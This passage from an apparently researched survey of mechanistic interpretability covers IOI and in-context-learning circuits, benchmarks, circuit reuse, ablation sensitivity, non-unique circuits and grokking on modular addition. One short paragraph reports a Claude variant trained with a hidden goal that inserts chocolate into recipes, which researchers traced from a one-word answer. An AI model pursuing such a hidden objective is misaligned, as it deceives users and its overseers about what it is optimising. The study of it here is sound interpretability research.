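The researchers found the circuit by working backwards from the output with a technique they call path patching. It replaces what a head sends along one route, such as the direct route to the logits, with what that head sends when the model runs on a sentence containing three unrelated names. The other heads stay frozen. If the gap between the two logits shrinks, that route carried information the model used. The researchers first looked for the heads that write the answer, then for the heads that feed those, and so on back towards the input.

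| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", find the first one and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Produce the same signal by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Bring the signal to the end of the sentence and turn attention away from "John" |
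| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the ordinary name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads carry two pieces of information, which name occurred twice and where it first stood. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in outputs from sentences in which one or both were wrong. The results came close to a simple sum:

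logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Position is 1 if the signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. The second term takes the same values, or 0 for an unrelated name. With the right position and an unrelated name, the formula gives 2.31, and the measured value was 2.45. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so "John" is now the more likely of the two names. The position of the repeated name affects the model's output more than the name itself does.

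When the researchers removed all three name movers to check that they had found them all, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads unexpectedly took over. They kept the eight backup heads with the largest effect, a cut-off they call arbitrary. Only four of these behave much like ordinary name movers, and one of the others mainly attends to "John".

Wang and colleagues then tested the whole circuit in three ways. In one, they replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output, and the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. A smaller circuit with 13 of the 26 heads scored about as well, so this test alone can't show that nothing is missing.

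The second test, for completeness, was stricter than the version described earlier. The researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether both got worse by the same amount. The circuit passed when they removed heads at random or one class at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found sets of heads for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the entire original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed several classes and had no obvious meaning. Something in the model compensates for the removed heads in a way that isn't shown in the circuit diagram.

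In the third test, every head turned out to contribute at least 1% of the logit difference under some condition, so none was superfluous.

They also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the share of wrong choices from 0.7% to 23.4%. A similar sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%, which rules out the extra length as the cause. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

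The largest gap in the explanation is the role of the MLP layers, which the researchers left for later work. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm to performance, but the model couldn't do the task with all of them removed. The researchers also couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

### Labelling sentences from a few examples

The most detailed recent analysis covers a more useful ability, learning a task from examples in the prompt. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave models up to a dozen lines, each with a short sentence, an arrow and an invented label. Sentences about pleasant things might be labelled "foo" and complaints "bar". The last line ends at the arrow, and the model has to supply the label. It can't have memorised the answer, because nothing in its training connected "foo" with pleasant things.

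In Qwen3-4B, the model studied most closely, about twenty "writer" heads in the middle layers add to each label token the class of the sentence before it, so the label's position stores both the label and the class. At the final arrow, two heads compute much of the new sentence's class. About ninety "reader" heads then attend to the labels whose stored class matches and copy them. Later heads and MLP layers turn much of this copied information into logits.

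Two other groups of heads regulate this. Sixteen heads in the early layers detect whether a label has already appeared. If no label in the prompt repeats, the readers attend mostly to the first token and copy nothing useful. About two dozen "brake" heads lower the logit of the most recent label, which the readers would otherwise favour.

Gao and Gao describe a reader's attention with a formula that shows how this switch works:

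share on matching labels = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + r)

Here N is the number of labels in the prompt and n is the number that match. The factor e^L measures how much more attention a matching label attracts than a non-matching one, and r stands for everything else, mostly the first token. In an invented example, two of four labels match and e^L = 4. If r is 20, the matching labels get 8/30 of the attention, or 27%. If r is 2, they get 8/12, or 67%. The repetition signal mainly reduces the attention the first token attracts, and has much less effect on how matching labels compare with non-matching ones. With constants fitted for each head, the formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen. It failed on prompts with eighteen examples, where it predicted too much attention for more than 90% of the heads.

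The evidence for the memory comes from pairs of prompts that differ in one place. Gao and Gao measured each effect in nats, a logarithmic unit in which 2 nats make one label about seven times as probable as the other. Replacing one example sentence with one of the opposite class moved the answer by 2.87 nats, while replacing it with another of the same class moved it by only 0.08. Of the 2.87 nats, 2.35 came through the numbers that determine where upper-layer heads attend, which is where a stored class should act.

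No single reader head has much effect. Removing the most important one caused a drop of 0.09 nats, while removing twenty together caused a drop of 0.74 and removing twenty random heads caused none. Gao and Gao attribute this to the strength of each head's output. No head adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer directly, so a lead of 1.3 nats must come from at least seven heads.

Keeping only 79 named heads preserved about 60% of the model's lead for the right label. A later version with 189 of Qwen's 1,152 heads gave the right label a larger lead than the full model did, because many of the omitted heads reduce that lead. Both tests replaced heads only at the final arrow, so they check how the model reads its memory. The evidence for how it writes the memory comes from the paired prompts.

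The same mechanism appeared in two other models, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, though with different heads and a weaker switch in Llama. Gao and Gao also looked at the order in which the mechanism's parts appear during training. They limit their claim to two classes, short sentences, mostly single-token labels and at most twelve examples.

### What makes a task analysable

The tasks in the table are more alike than chance would explain. Usually the answer is a single token, many prompts follow one template, each prompt is paired with another that differs in one respect, and the model nearly always answers correctly.

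A single number can measure success when the answer is one token long, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Patching and gradients both need a number like this. In a longer answer, each token the model generates is added to the input, so each token has its own computation. Wang and colleagues therefore used only names that are one token long, and *Architecture, Not Scale* filtered its IOI sentences the same way.

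Prompts made from the same template have the same kind of word at each position. When Wang and colleagues replaced a head's activity with its average, they computed the average separately for each template. An average across templates might have mixed verbs with names at the seventh token, and using it would have destroyed the grammar along with the information about who was who.

Partner prompts isolate the information of interest. If two sentences differ only in a name, patching from one to the other changes only what depends on that name. Using them correctly takes care. In an early version of one test, Gao and Gao mistakenly averaged over prompts with different pairs of labels, which shifted results by up to a nat, more than many of the effects they were measuring.

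The choice of partner can change the task being analysed. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, gives the example of replacing a name in an IOI sentence with a random one. The resulting circuit explains how the model prefers the right name to a random one, but not how it produces the right name at all.

Mueller and colleagues also say that a model should generally do a task well before anyone analyses it, because a model that mostly guesses may have no mechanism to find. Failures can still be informative. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* uses IOI partly because GPT-2 small gets some of the prompts wrong, and partly for the familiar reasons that the task has a one-token answer, controlled templates and an existing literature to compare with.

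Attribution graphs need no template, and a partner prompt is useful but optional. They still explain only one token at a time, and Ameisen and colleagues say they focused on cases where the frozen attention patterns were not too much of a problem.

Wang and colleagues also chose a task whose procedure a person can state in three lines. This was sensible for a first attempt, but it favours behaviours with short explanations. Success on such tasks is weak evidence that the rest of a model would be as easy to understand.

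### Behaviours these conditions leave out

Open-ended writing has no single right answer and no natural partner prompt. Lindsey and colleagues analysed a small part of it by finding one word that the rest of the text depends on. The second line of their rhyming couplet could have been written in many ways, but it had to rhyme with "grab it", so they traced its last word, "rabbit". When they suppressed the features for "rabbit" at the line break, the model rewrote the line to end in "habit". The same intervention at other positions had no effect. This explains how the model prepared one word, but reveals much less about how it chose the subject or the tone.

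Sometimes the researchers wrote the prompt to get a short answer. The Claude variant with a hidden goal had learned to put chocolate in recipes even where it didn't belong. To study this, they asked the model for the best ingredient in a soup and told it to answer in one word. It answered "Chocolate", so they could trace that one token instead of the hundreds in a full recipe.

Long reasoning is harder to compress. Bogdan and Macar point to its length and to chance, since the model picks many of the tokens partly at random and a second attempt at the same problem can take another route. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses sentences as the units of analysis. In one of its three methods, the model writes 100 continuations from a given sentence and 100 from an alternative with a different meaning, and the researchers compare the final answers. If 80 of the 100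 answers are correct with the original sentence and 50 with the alternative, the sentence matters a good deal, and the analyst knows where in a long text to look.

This method comes close to filling a gap in the earlier estimate for a 10,000-token trace, which lacked a way to choose which tokens to graph. It identifies sentences that mattered but doesn't produce the graph, so it can't show which heads or features produced those sentences or how later sentences used them.

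*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026) traces a long answer back to the words of the original prompt. Older tools for this were built for short answers. On long reasoning, they become very slow and tend to attribute the answer to the model's intermediate text instead of the prompt. The paper's method, FlashTrace, addresses both problems, but it too links one piece of text to another and doesn't describe a circuit.

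None of the studies in the table covers tool use, in which a model searches the web, runs code or edits files over many steps. An analyst could trace one decision, such as the token that names the tool. But the success of the whole attempt depends on many such decisions and on results from outside the model, so there is no single logit to trace.

### The benchmark's four tasks

Mueller and colleagues chose two tasks for their benchmark because researchers had studied them extensively. These were IOI and arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits. They added two more because researchers had hardly studied them. One is a set of simple multiple-choice questions about colours that include the answer, such as asking for the colour of a box just described as brown. The other is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a collection of school science questions that developers also use to compare language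 models. Mueller and colleagues say theirs was the first causal investigation of how language models answer ARC questions, seven years after its release.

They first checked how often four models answer correctly.

| Model | IOI | Colours | Addition | Subtraction | ARC, easy | ARC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 92% | 96% | 88% | 93% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 83% | 100% | 65% | 43% | 79% | 59% |
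| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% | 37% | 29% | 73% | 58% |
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 6% | 0% | 10% | 3% | 3% |

GPT-2 small, the model in which two of the best-known circuits were found, fails at every task here except IOI. Studying arithmetic or science questions therefore requires a larger model, where the circuits may work quite differently. Llama does worse on IOI than the much smaller GPT-2, so a capable model isn't necessarily suitable for studying an older task.

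The benchmark scores a method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. It gives two scores, and researchers often use "faithfulness" for both. The first measures how well the circuits perform the task, and the second measures how closely they match the full model, including the parts that make its answers worse. Gao and Gao's 189-head circuit would do very well on the first but lose points on the second because it outperforms the model.

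*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the same four tasks. A second track, on finding where a model stores a particular piece of information, added a fifth dataset called RAVEL. As a result, more groups now work on comparable material, but it covers only a few tasks. These benchmarks mostly score whether a method finds the right parts of a model. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* proposes what it calls the first benchmark for explaining circuits, built on small models whose circuits researchers know in advance.

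### Why nobody can give a percentage

Nobody can calculate what share of a model's abilities these studies cover, because there is no count of either the tasks analysed or the tasks the model can do.

Nobody has a complete list of what a language model can do, because its training data is text to predict rather than a set of labelled tasks, and users keep finding new things to ask for. Mueller and colleagues accept that any set of tasks or models they chose would be incomplete.

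The number of tasks analysed is just as uncertain, because there is no agreed rule for how much one task covers. IOI could count as one task, as 30 (one for each combination of template and name order), or as a small part of a larger task such as keeping track of who did what. The public dataset behind *Architecture, Not Scale* contains 26 million IOI sentences. Counting prompts would make coverage look very large, but all of these involve the same choice between two names. Addition could likewise count as one task or as two, with the last digit and the rough size of the sum counted separately.

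Counting circuits instead would be difficult because the circuits for two tasks may share most of their parts. Researchers are still studying how much they overlap, for example in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026). The count would also depend on the method. The ten Haiku studies describe features on individual prompts, while the IOI circuit consists of heads whose effects were averaged over thousands of sentences, so adding them together would mean little. No survey seems to give an agreed count.

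Lindsey and colleagues report a one-in-four success rate, which is sometimes the closest thing to a coverage figure, but it describes only the prompts they chose to try. To get a more meaningful figure, researchers would take a random sample of ordinary text and count how many of the model's predictions known circuits account for. They would first have to agree on what counts as accounting for a prediction, and then run every known circuit on text it wasn't designed for.

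## Does a circuit found on one task hold for other prompts and tasks?

The small number of analysed tasks would matter less if models used the same circuits for many purposes. The circuit for choosing "Mary" over "John" might then also explain how a model chooses a colour or a date, and a few dozen analyses could account for much of what the model does. If a model instead used a different circuit for every task, researchers would have to analyse each one from scratch. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) point out in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* that the resulting collection of circuits would be no easier to understand than the whole model.

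### From names to colours

Merullo and colleagues compared IOI with a task called coloured objects. Each prompt lists three things on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. One solved example at the start is enough to make the model always answer with one of the three colours. GPT-2 small did poorly on this task, so they used the larger GPT-2 medium, after confirming that it solves IOI with much the same circuit as the small model.

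In both tasks the model has to pick one word from a list in the prompt and copy it. Heads in early layers detect a repeated word, such as "John" in IOI or "pencil" in coloured objects, and mover heads in late layers copy the answer. The steps in between differ. In IOI, inhibition heads make the mover heads attend less to the repeated name. In coloured objects, "content gatherer" heads bring information about the pencil to the end of the prompt, which makes the mover heads attend more to its colour.

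The two circuits contained 32 different heads between them and shared 25 (78%) when only the most important 2% of heads were counted. The only new heads in the coloured objects circuit were three content gatherers, so someone who understood the IOI circuit would already understand most of this one.

The researchers then used the IOI circuit to repair the circuit for the colour task. GPT-2 medium answered 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. Its inhibition heads were active, but they attended to the right colour as well as the wrong ones, so they gave no useful signal. When the researchers forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

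This isn't a practical fix, because the researchers had to know the wrong colours in advance. Redirecting only the negative mover head to the wrong colours raised accuracy to 78.1%, but that was bound to help because the head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Redirecting only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, which is better evidence of reuse. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. The link between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore also works in a task where the model doesn't normally make good use of it.

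Merullo and colleagues chose the coloured-objects task partly because it seemed to need a similar strategy to IOI. The circuits for less similar tasks overlapped much less with the IOI circuit. The IOI circuit included only three of the 18 components used for completing a span of years and four of the 16 used for naming a country's capital, and all four were mover heads.

The overlap also shrank in larger models. Among the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the answer in each task, IOI and coloured objects shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Many of the GPT-2 XL heads still had similar functions across the two tasks, so an analyst could reuse the description of the mechanism but would have to find the heads again.

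### Parts that every task needs

Later studies found overlapping circuits for other groups of similar tasks, such as continuing different kinds of sequence. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, object that these studies don't show whether two tasks share a part because they use the same method or, more simply, because the model needs that part for everything.

An invented example shows why the usual tests miss the difference between shared and task-specific components. Suppose a model has an early MLP layer M that every task relies on, a head H that copies names and a head D that reads digits. The circuit for a name task is M and H, and the circuit for addition is M and D. M looks essential to the name circuit because it appears in the circuit of every name prompt, and removing it lowers accuracy on names from 100% to 20%. But removing the addition circuit also removes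 M, so accuracy on names falls by the same 80 points. Leaving M out of both circuits would make them easy to tell apart, because removing H might lower accuracy on names by 60 points, while removing D would not lower it at all.

Li and Subramani looked for this problem in five open models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used six tasks: IOI, two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and hard ARC science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every part of the model and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. They defined each task's circuit as the parts that appear in at least half of its prompt circuits.

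They calculated three measures. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The other two come from setting parts to zero and testing the model on 200 new prompts:

necessity = (accuracy without random parts − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

specificity gap = drop from removing the task's own circuit − average drop from removing the other five tasks' circuits

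In the invented example, the gap is 80 − 80 = 0 with M in both circuits and 60 − 0 = 60 without it.

The researchers scored model parts with two refinements of attribution patching. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between two prompts, and RelP freezes attention and halves gradients, much as the ADAG team did when tracing neurons. The table gives the median for reuse and the mean for the other measures, across all models and tasks.

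| Parts | Scoring method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Circuits made of heads and MLP layers were consistent from prompt to prompt but hardly specific to their task. With EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but most of their neurons changed with the prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, a prompt's circuit had about 24,000 neurons, while a task's circuit, made up of neurons shared across prompts, had about 2,200 on average. Based on the necessity scores, these shared neurons still mattered a good deal.

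The MLP layers explain much of the overlap between component-level circuits. In Gemma 2 2B, each prompt's circuit contains 24 of the model's 234 components, which are 208 attention heads and 26 MLP layers. EAP-IG scored the MLP layers so highly that they filled nearly all 24 places. Two circuits made up entirely of MLP layers would share at least 22 of them, whatever the tasks. In the Gemma models, IOI and true-or-false logic had identical circuits.

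This also weakens the necessity result. The researchers intended the random control to contain the same mix of parts as the circuit, but in Gemma too few MLP layers remain outside the circuit for that. Part of the 0.56 may therefore arise only because MLP layers matter more than attention heads.

Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads in their 78%, so Li and Subramani's result doesn't directly contradict that figure. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, only three of which were attention heads. One of the three attended mostly to the start of the text. Another attended to digits in addition and to names in IOI, so it seems to have a general function. The small overlap between IOI and completing a span of years suggests that the heads IOI shares with coloured objects are not simply needed for every task.

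To test whether shared parts were masking task-specific ones, as M does in the example, Li and Subramani removed only the parts that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. In most cases, this hurt performance on the other tasks about as much as on the task itself. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive parts reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

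The researchers repeated the study on Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders, but these didn't combine the advantages of both kinds of circuit either. Average reuse was 17.3% for features, compared with 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% on every task for heads and MLP layers. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and had about a tenth as many parts, so they may still be quicker to read.

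Results on IOI suggest one reason why finer parts vary so much. Removing the 256 features shared by its prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing the features that mattered most on each prompt greatly reduced the probability of the right name. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. If so, a circuit limited to shared features would leave out how the model selects the name, which is the step the analyst wants to explain.

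They suggest that a circuit might be better defined as a "fuzzy" set of parts that varies with the input. They also accept that models may use general-purpose parts to handle new situations, in which case the shared parts deserve study for their own sake. They tested only tasks with short answers, and didn't test cross-layer transcoders or models above 4 billion parameters, where the results could differ.

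### Changes in wording

A circuit that depends on its template may not hold when the wording changes, but there is little evidence on this. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), Nainani and colleagues tested the IOI circuit on altered prompts in 2024 and found that the model reused it with additional input connections. The original diagram was therefore a good starting point but incomplete for the altered prompts.

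*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* also reports partial reuse between symbolic and ordinary-language prompts. Intervening on heads chosen using only the symbolic prompts also had an effect on the ordinary-language ones. But both kinds of prompt require a yes-or-no answer, so the heads may only help produce that kind of answer.

The IOI circuit matches the model unevenly even on the original IOI templates. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the circuit recovered more of the model's performance when the repeated name came first in the sentence. Scores also varied widely between individual prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points and a few extreme scores reaching tens of thousands of percent. A good average can therefore hide many prompts on which the circuit behaves unlike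 the model. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases too.

### Scores that depend on the test

Wang and colleagues' 87% figure for the IOI circuit also depends on how they ran the test. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and changed one testing choice at a time.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
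| Insert activity from another prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not just outside those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Calculate the average activity from more prompts | Higher |
| Take a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages | Substantially higher |

The last change can greatly affect the result. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on one prompt and 1 point above it on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 1.5. Adding the margins before dividing gives 4.5 / 5, or 90%. Taking a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. The second method makes it look as if the circuit outperforms the model.

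The IOI circuit specifies connections at particular token positions. When it was tested in that form, its median score was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues think a result like this would have made the original researchers less confident and might have led them to a different circuit. They also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method, so scores from different studies aren't directly comparable.

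No single ablation method is always right, because the choice of method helps define the task. Replacing a head's activity with its average over IOI sentences keeps the information those sentences share, including that a name should come next, so the resulting circuit explains which name the model outputs. Setting the activity to zero removes that shared information too, so the circuit must also include the parts that make the model predict a name.

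Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny transformer that they knew to be correct because its weights came from a written program instead of training. At each position, it outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One connection carries only each character's position, which is the same for every text of a given length. Zeroing that connection breaks the program, but replacing its signal with one from another text changes nothing. Earlier researchers had treated the circuit defined by zeroing as the correct answer and concluded that three automatic methods made mistakes. Those methods used or approximated replacement, and all three recovered the right circuit perfectly when Miller and colleagues judged them against the circuit defined by replacement.

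Researchers can partly address this by describing their procedure exactly and ablating connections when they test a claim about connections. Li and Subramani also repeated their main experiments, ablating with averages instead of zeros. For heads and MLP layers, the accuracy drops from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97, and their conclusions held.

Their result was much more sensitive to how they found the circuits. Changing the scoring method altered a circuit more than changing the task did. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared parts divided by the number of distinct parts across both. For the same task, circuits found with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, had an overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

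### Several circuits for one behaviour

Better tests may still not single out one circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to examine every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build this from simpler steps, including

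(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

A network can compute the exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs by checking that at least one is true and that they are not both true. It can also check separately for each acceptable case, where only the first input is true or only the second is. Both methods always give the same answer, so the one a network uses can be identified only from its intermediate steps.

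Méloux and colleagues found 85 different circuits in this network that each gave the right answer every time without the rest of it. For each circuit, they then listed every way of reading its neurons as logical steps that fitted the neurons' activity, and found about 536 on average, or more than 45,000 in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and used interventions to look for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

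An "exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so testing on it rules out far fewer explanations than testing on ordinary text would. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks. But the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Language models are much larger and do far more tasks, so we can't tell from these experiments which effect is stronger in them. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a bigger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears in them.

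Overlap between tasks would be hard to interpret if each task had many valid circuits. With thousands for each task, a researcher comparing one from each could find that they share most of their parts or hardly any, depending on which two they picked. This is less of a problem for the repair of the colour circuit, because it tested a prediction about what certain heads would do.

After others warned that an intervention can work by activating a route the model normally leaves dormant, researchers argued in 2024 that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Such an explanation may be enough for someone who only wants to change an answer, but not for someone who wants to know how the model reached it. In these experiments, picking the smallest circuit didn't help, because size alone couldn't single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring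 an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, or to pass several different kinds of test.

### Connections that hold for every prompt

Ameisen and colleagues tried another way to get beyond individual prompts, by reading the weights between transcoder features directly. In an attribution graph, activations and the weights of routes through attention heads change with the prompt. But a feature can affect a later feature at the same token position directly through the residual stream, and the weight of that route is the same for every prompt, apart from rescaling. A full table of these "global weights" would describe connections that the replacement model can use on any prompt.

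Ameisen and colleagues found that global weights are often harder to interpret than attribution graphs because of interference. Each feature writes to the residual stream in one direction and reads from it in another. There are far more features than dimensions, so the directions of unrelated features have to overlap slightly, and every overlap appears as a global weight.

A rough calculation shows the scale of the problem. In a residual stream of 1,000 numbers, two random directions of length 1 typically overlap by about

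1 / √1,000 ≈ 0.03

The chance overlap between any two features is usually small, but a feature may have ten million others to overlap with. About 8,000 of those overlaps would be greater than 0.1 by chance alone, so a real connection with a weight of 0.1 would be lost among them. An attribution graph largely avoids this problem because it includes only the features active on the prompt, which removes the accidental weights of all the others. The table of global weights has no such filter. An analyst could ignore pairs of features that are rarely active together, but the result would then depend on the text used to measure how often they are.

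Ameisen and colleagues used global weights to understand how a model adds small numbers. One feature represents sums in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, 200 are of this kind, and all of them end in 5, so a single connection from this feature to one for "the sum ends in 5" can help with all 200. There are only 55 such pairs of final digits, so 55 features of this kind would be enough to get the last digit of every sum right. An analyst who traced one sum at a time would keep finding the same few connections.

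Addition suits this approach unusually well because arithmetic determines which connections make sense, so accidental weights are easier to recognise. For refusals or rhymes, nobody can work out the right connections in advance, so success on addition is weak evidence that global weights would be readable for those tasks.

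## Why does a finished circuit not show how training produced it?

Even a complete and readable table of global weights would describe only the finished model, not how training arrived at it. Two equations separate the mechanism from its origin:

output = f(weights, input)

weights = T(data, training recipe, seed)

A circuit is a readable description of part of f, for weights that are already fixed. T is the training process that chose those weights. Knowing the result of T doesn't reveal the route, because each weight ends up as

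final weight = starting weight + sum of all its updates

and nobody can recover the terms of a sum from the total. A weight that started at 0.2 and ended at 0.5 may have risen steadily, or it may have gone up to 2 and come back down.

Training can therefore reach the same circuit in different ways, and it can also produce different circuits for the same task, depending on the random seed or the network's design. A description of the finished circuit does not show when it appeared, which data it needed, or why training produced it instead of another that would have worked as well.

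This is easiest to check on a network small enough that researchers understand its circuit almost completely. They usually choose one that does modular addition, which wraps around as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1.

### Adding numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112, with sums wrapping around to 0 after 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

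The network places each number at an angle on a circle. A clock face works the same way, with 30° per hour, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3. It then combines these by two rules from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The result is (0.87, 0.5), the cosine and sine of 30°, which is where 1 is on the clock. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score of

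cos(30° × (10 + 3 − c))

The right answer, 1, scores cos 360° = 1. Its neighbours, 12 and 2, score 0.87. This margin is small, so the network repeats the calculation on other circles with different steps. On a circle with 150° per hour, the right answer again scores 1, but 12 and 2 score −0.87. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other.

The real network used five circles, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 360°/113, and these multiples are its key frequencies. Sums of cosines at the five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any one of them from the output made the predictions clearly worse, and keeping only these five reduced the error by 70%. Few circuits in language models have such strong evidence.

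### The build-up before the jump

The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on new ones. Its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". From accuracy alone, the circuit would appear to have formed at the jump.

Nanda and colleagues used the finished circuit to re-examine the training run, measuring the network's error in two ways. The first kept only the five key frequencies in the output, to see how well the circuit already worked. The second removed only those frequencies and measured the error on the training sums. This removal should disrupt answers from the circuit but leave memorised answers mostly intact, because memorised answers don't depend on a handful of frequencies.

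| Phase | Epochs | Error on new sums | What the measures showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | The network learned the training sums without using the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | The training answers came to depend more and more on the five frequencies |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Dropped suddenly | The memorised solution disappeared |

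The circuit had therefore been growing for thousands of epochs before the jump. Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup to weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training. The circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does, so once it was complete, the network could drop the memorised solution without losing accuracy.

The researchers needed the finished circuit to know which frequencies to look for. But they got the timing by applying the measures to earlier states of the network. Barez and colleagues say that researchers typically get such measures by analysing the finished mechanism first and then going back to the checkpoints, and that this has worked most completely for grokking.

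Training can also produce the same kind of circuit in quite a different way. When Nanda and colleagues gave networks enough of the sums to train on, the error on new sums fell together with the error on the training sums, without the delay. Networks trained on different amounts of data learned broadly the same algorithm. Barez and colleagues also describe work in which changing the size of the starting weights was enough to cause or eliminate grokking. Someone who knew only the trigonometric algorithm therefore couldn't tell whether the network had first spent thousands of epochs memorising.

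Nanda and colleagues couldn't predict when the jump would come. Their analysis also doesn't explain why the network settled on frequencies such as 14 and 35 instead of 15 and 36. Because 113 is prime, each of these frequencies puts all 113 numbers at separate points on the circle, so the task gives no reason to prefer one.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, suggest where the choice comes from. They studied a simpler network, with 512 neurons and no attention, that added numbers from 0 to 22. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all 11 possible frequencies and ends with just one. The frequency that remains is the one that starts out strongest and whose waves in the neuron's input and output weights are best aligned, because it grows fastest. He, Wang and colleagues prove this for a simplified version of the network. If something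 similar happens in the transformer, the choice of 14 depended on random starting weights that training has since overwritten, so the finished circuit doesn't show them.

### Clock or pizza?

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on the same task, using numbers from 0 to 58, and found what looked like a different algorithm. In some of the networks, they fixed the attention pattern so that it couldn't respond to the input. Without ordinary attention, a network can't easily multiply cosines and sines, as the first algorithm requires, but these networks still learned to get every sum right.

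They did it by averaging the positions of the two numbers. On a clock face, 10 and 3 add up to 1, as do 12 and 1, and 5 and 8. The midpoints between the numbers in each pair all lie on one straight line through the centre. Pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on a different line, so the network can find the answer by checking which line the midpoint is on. The areas around these lines look like pizza slices, so Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the pizza and the earlier one the clock.

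The pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. This weakness appears in the formula for the score as an extra factor:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

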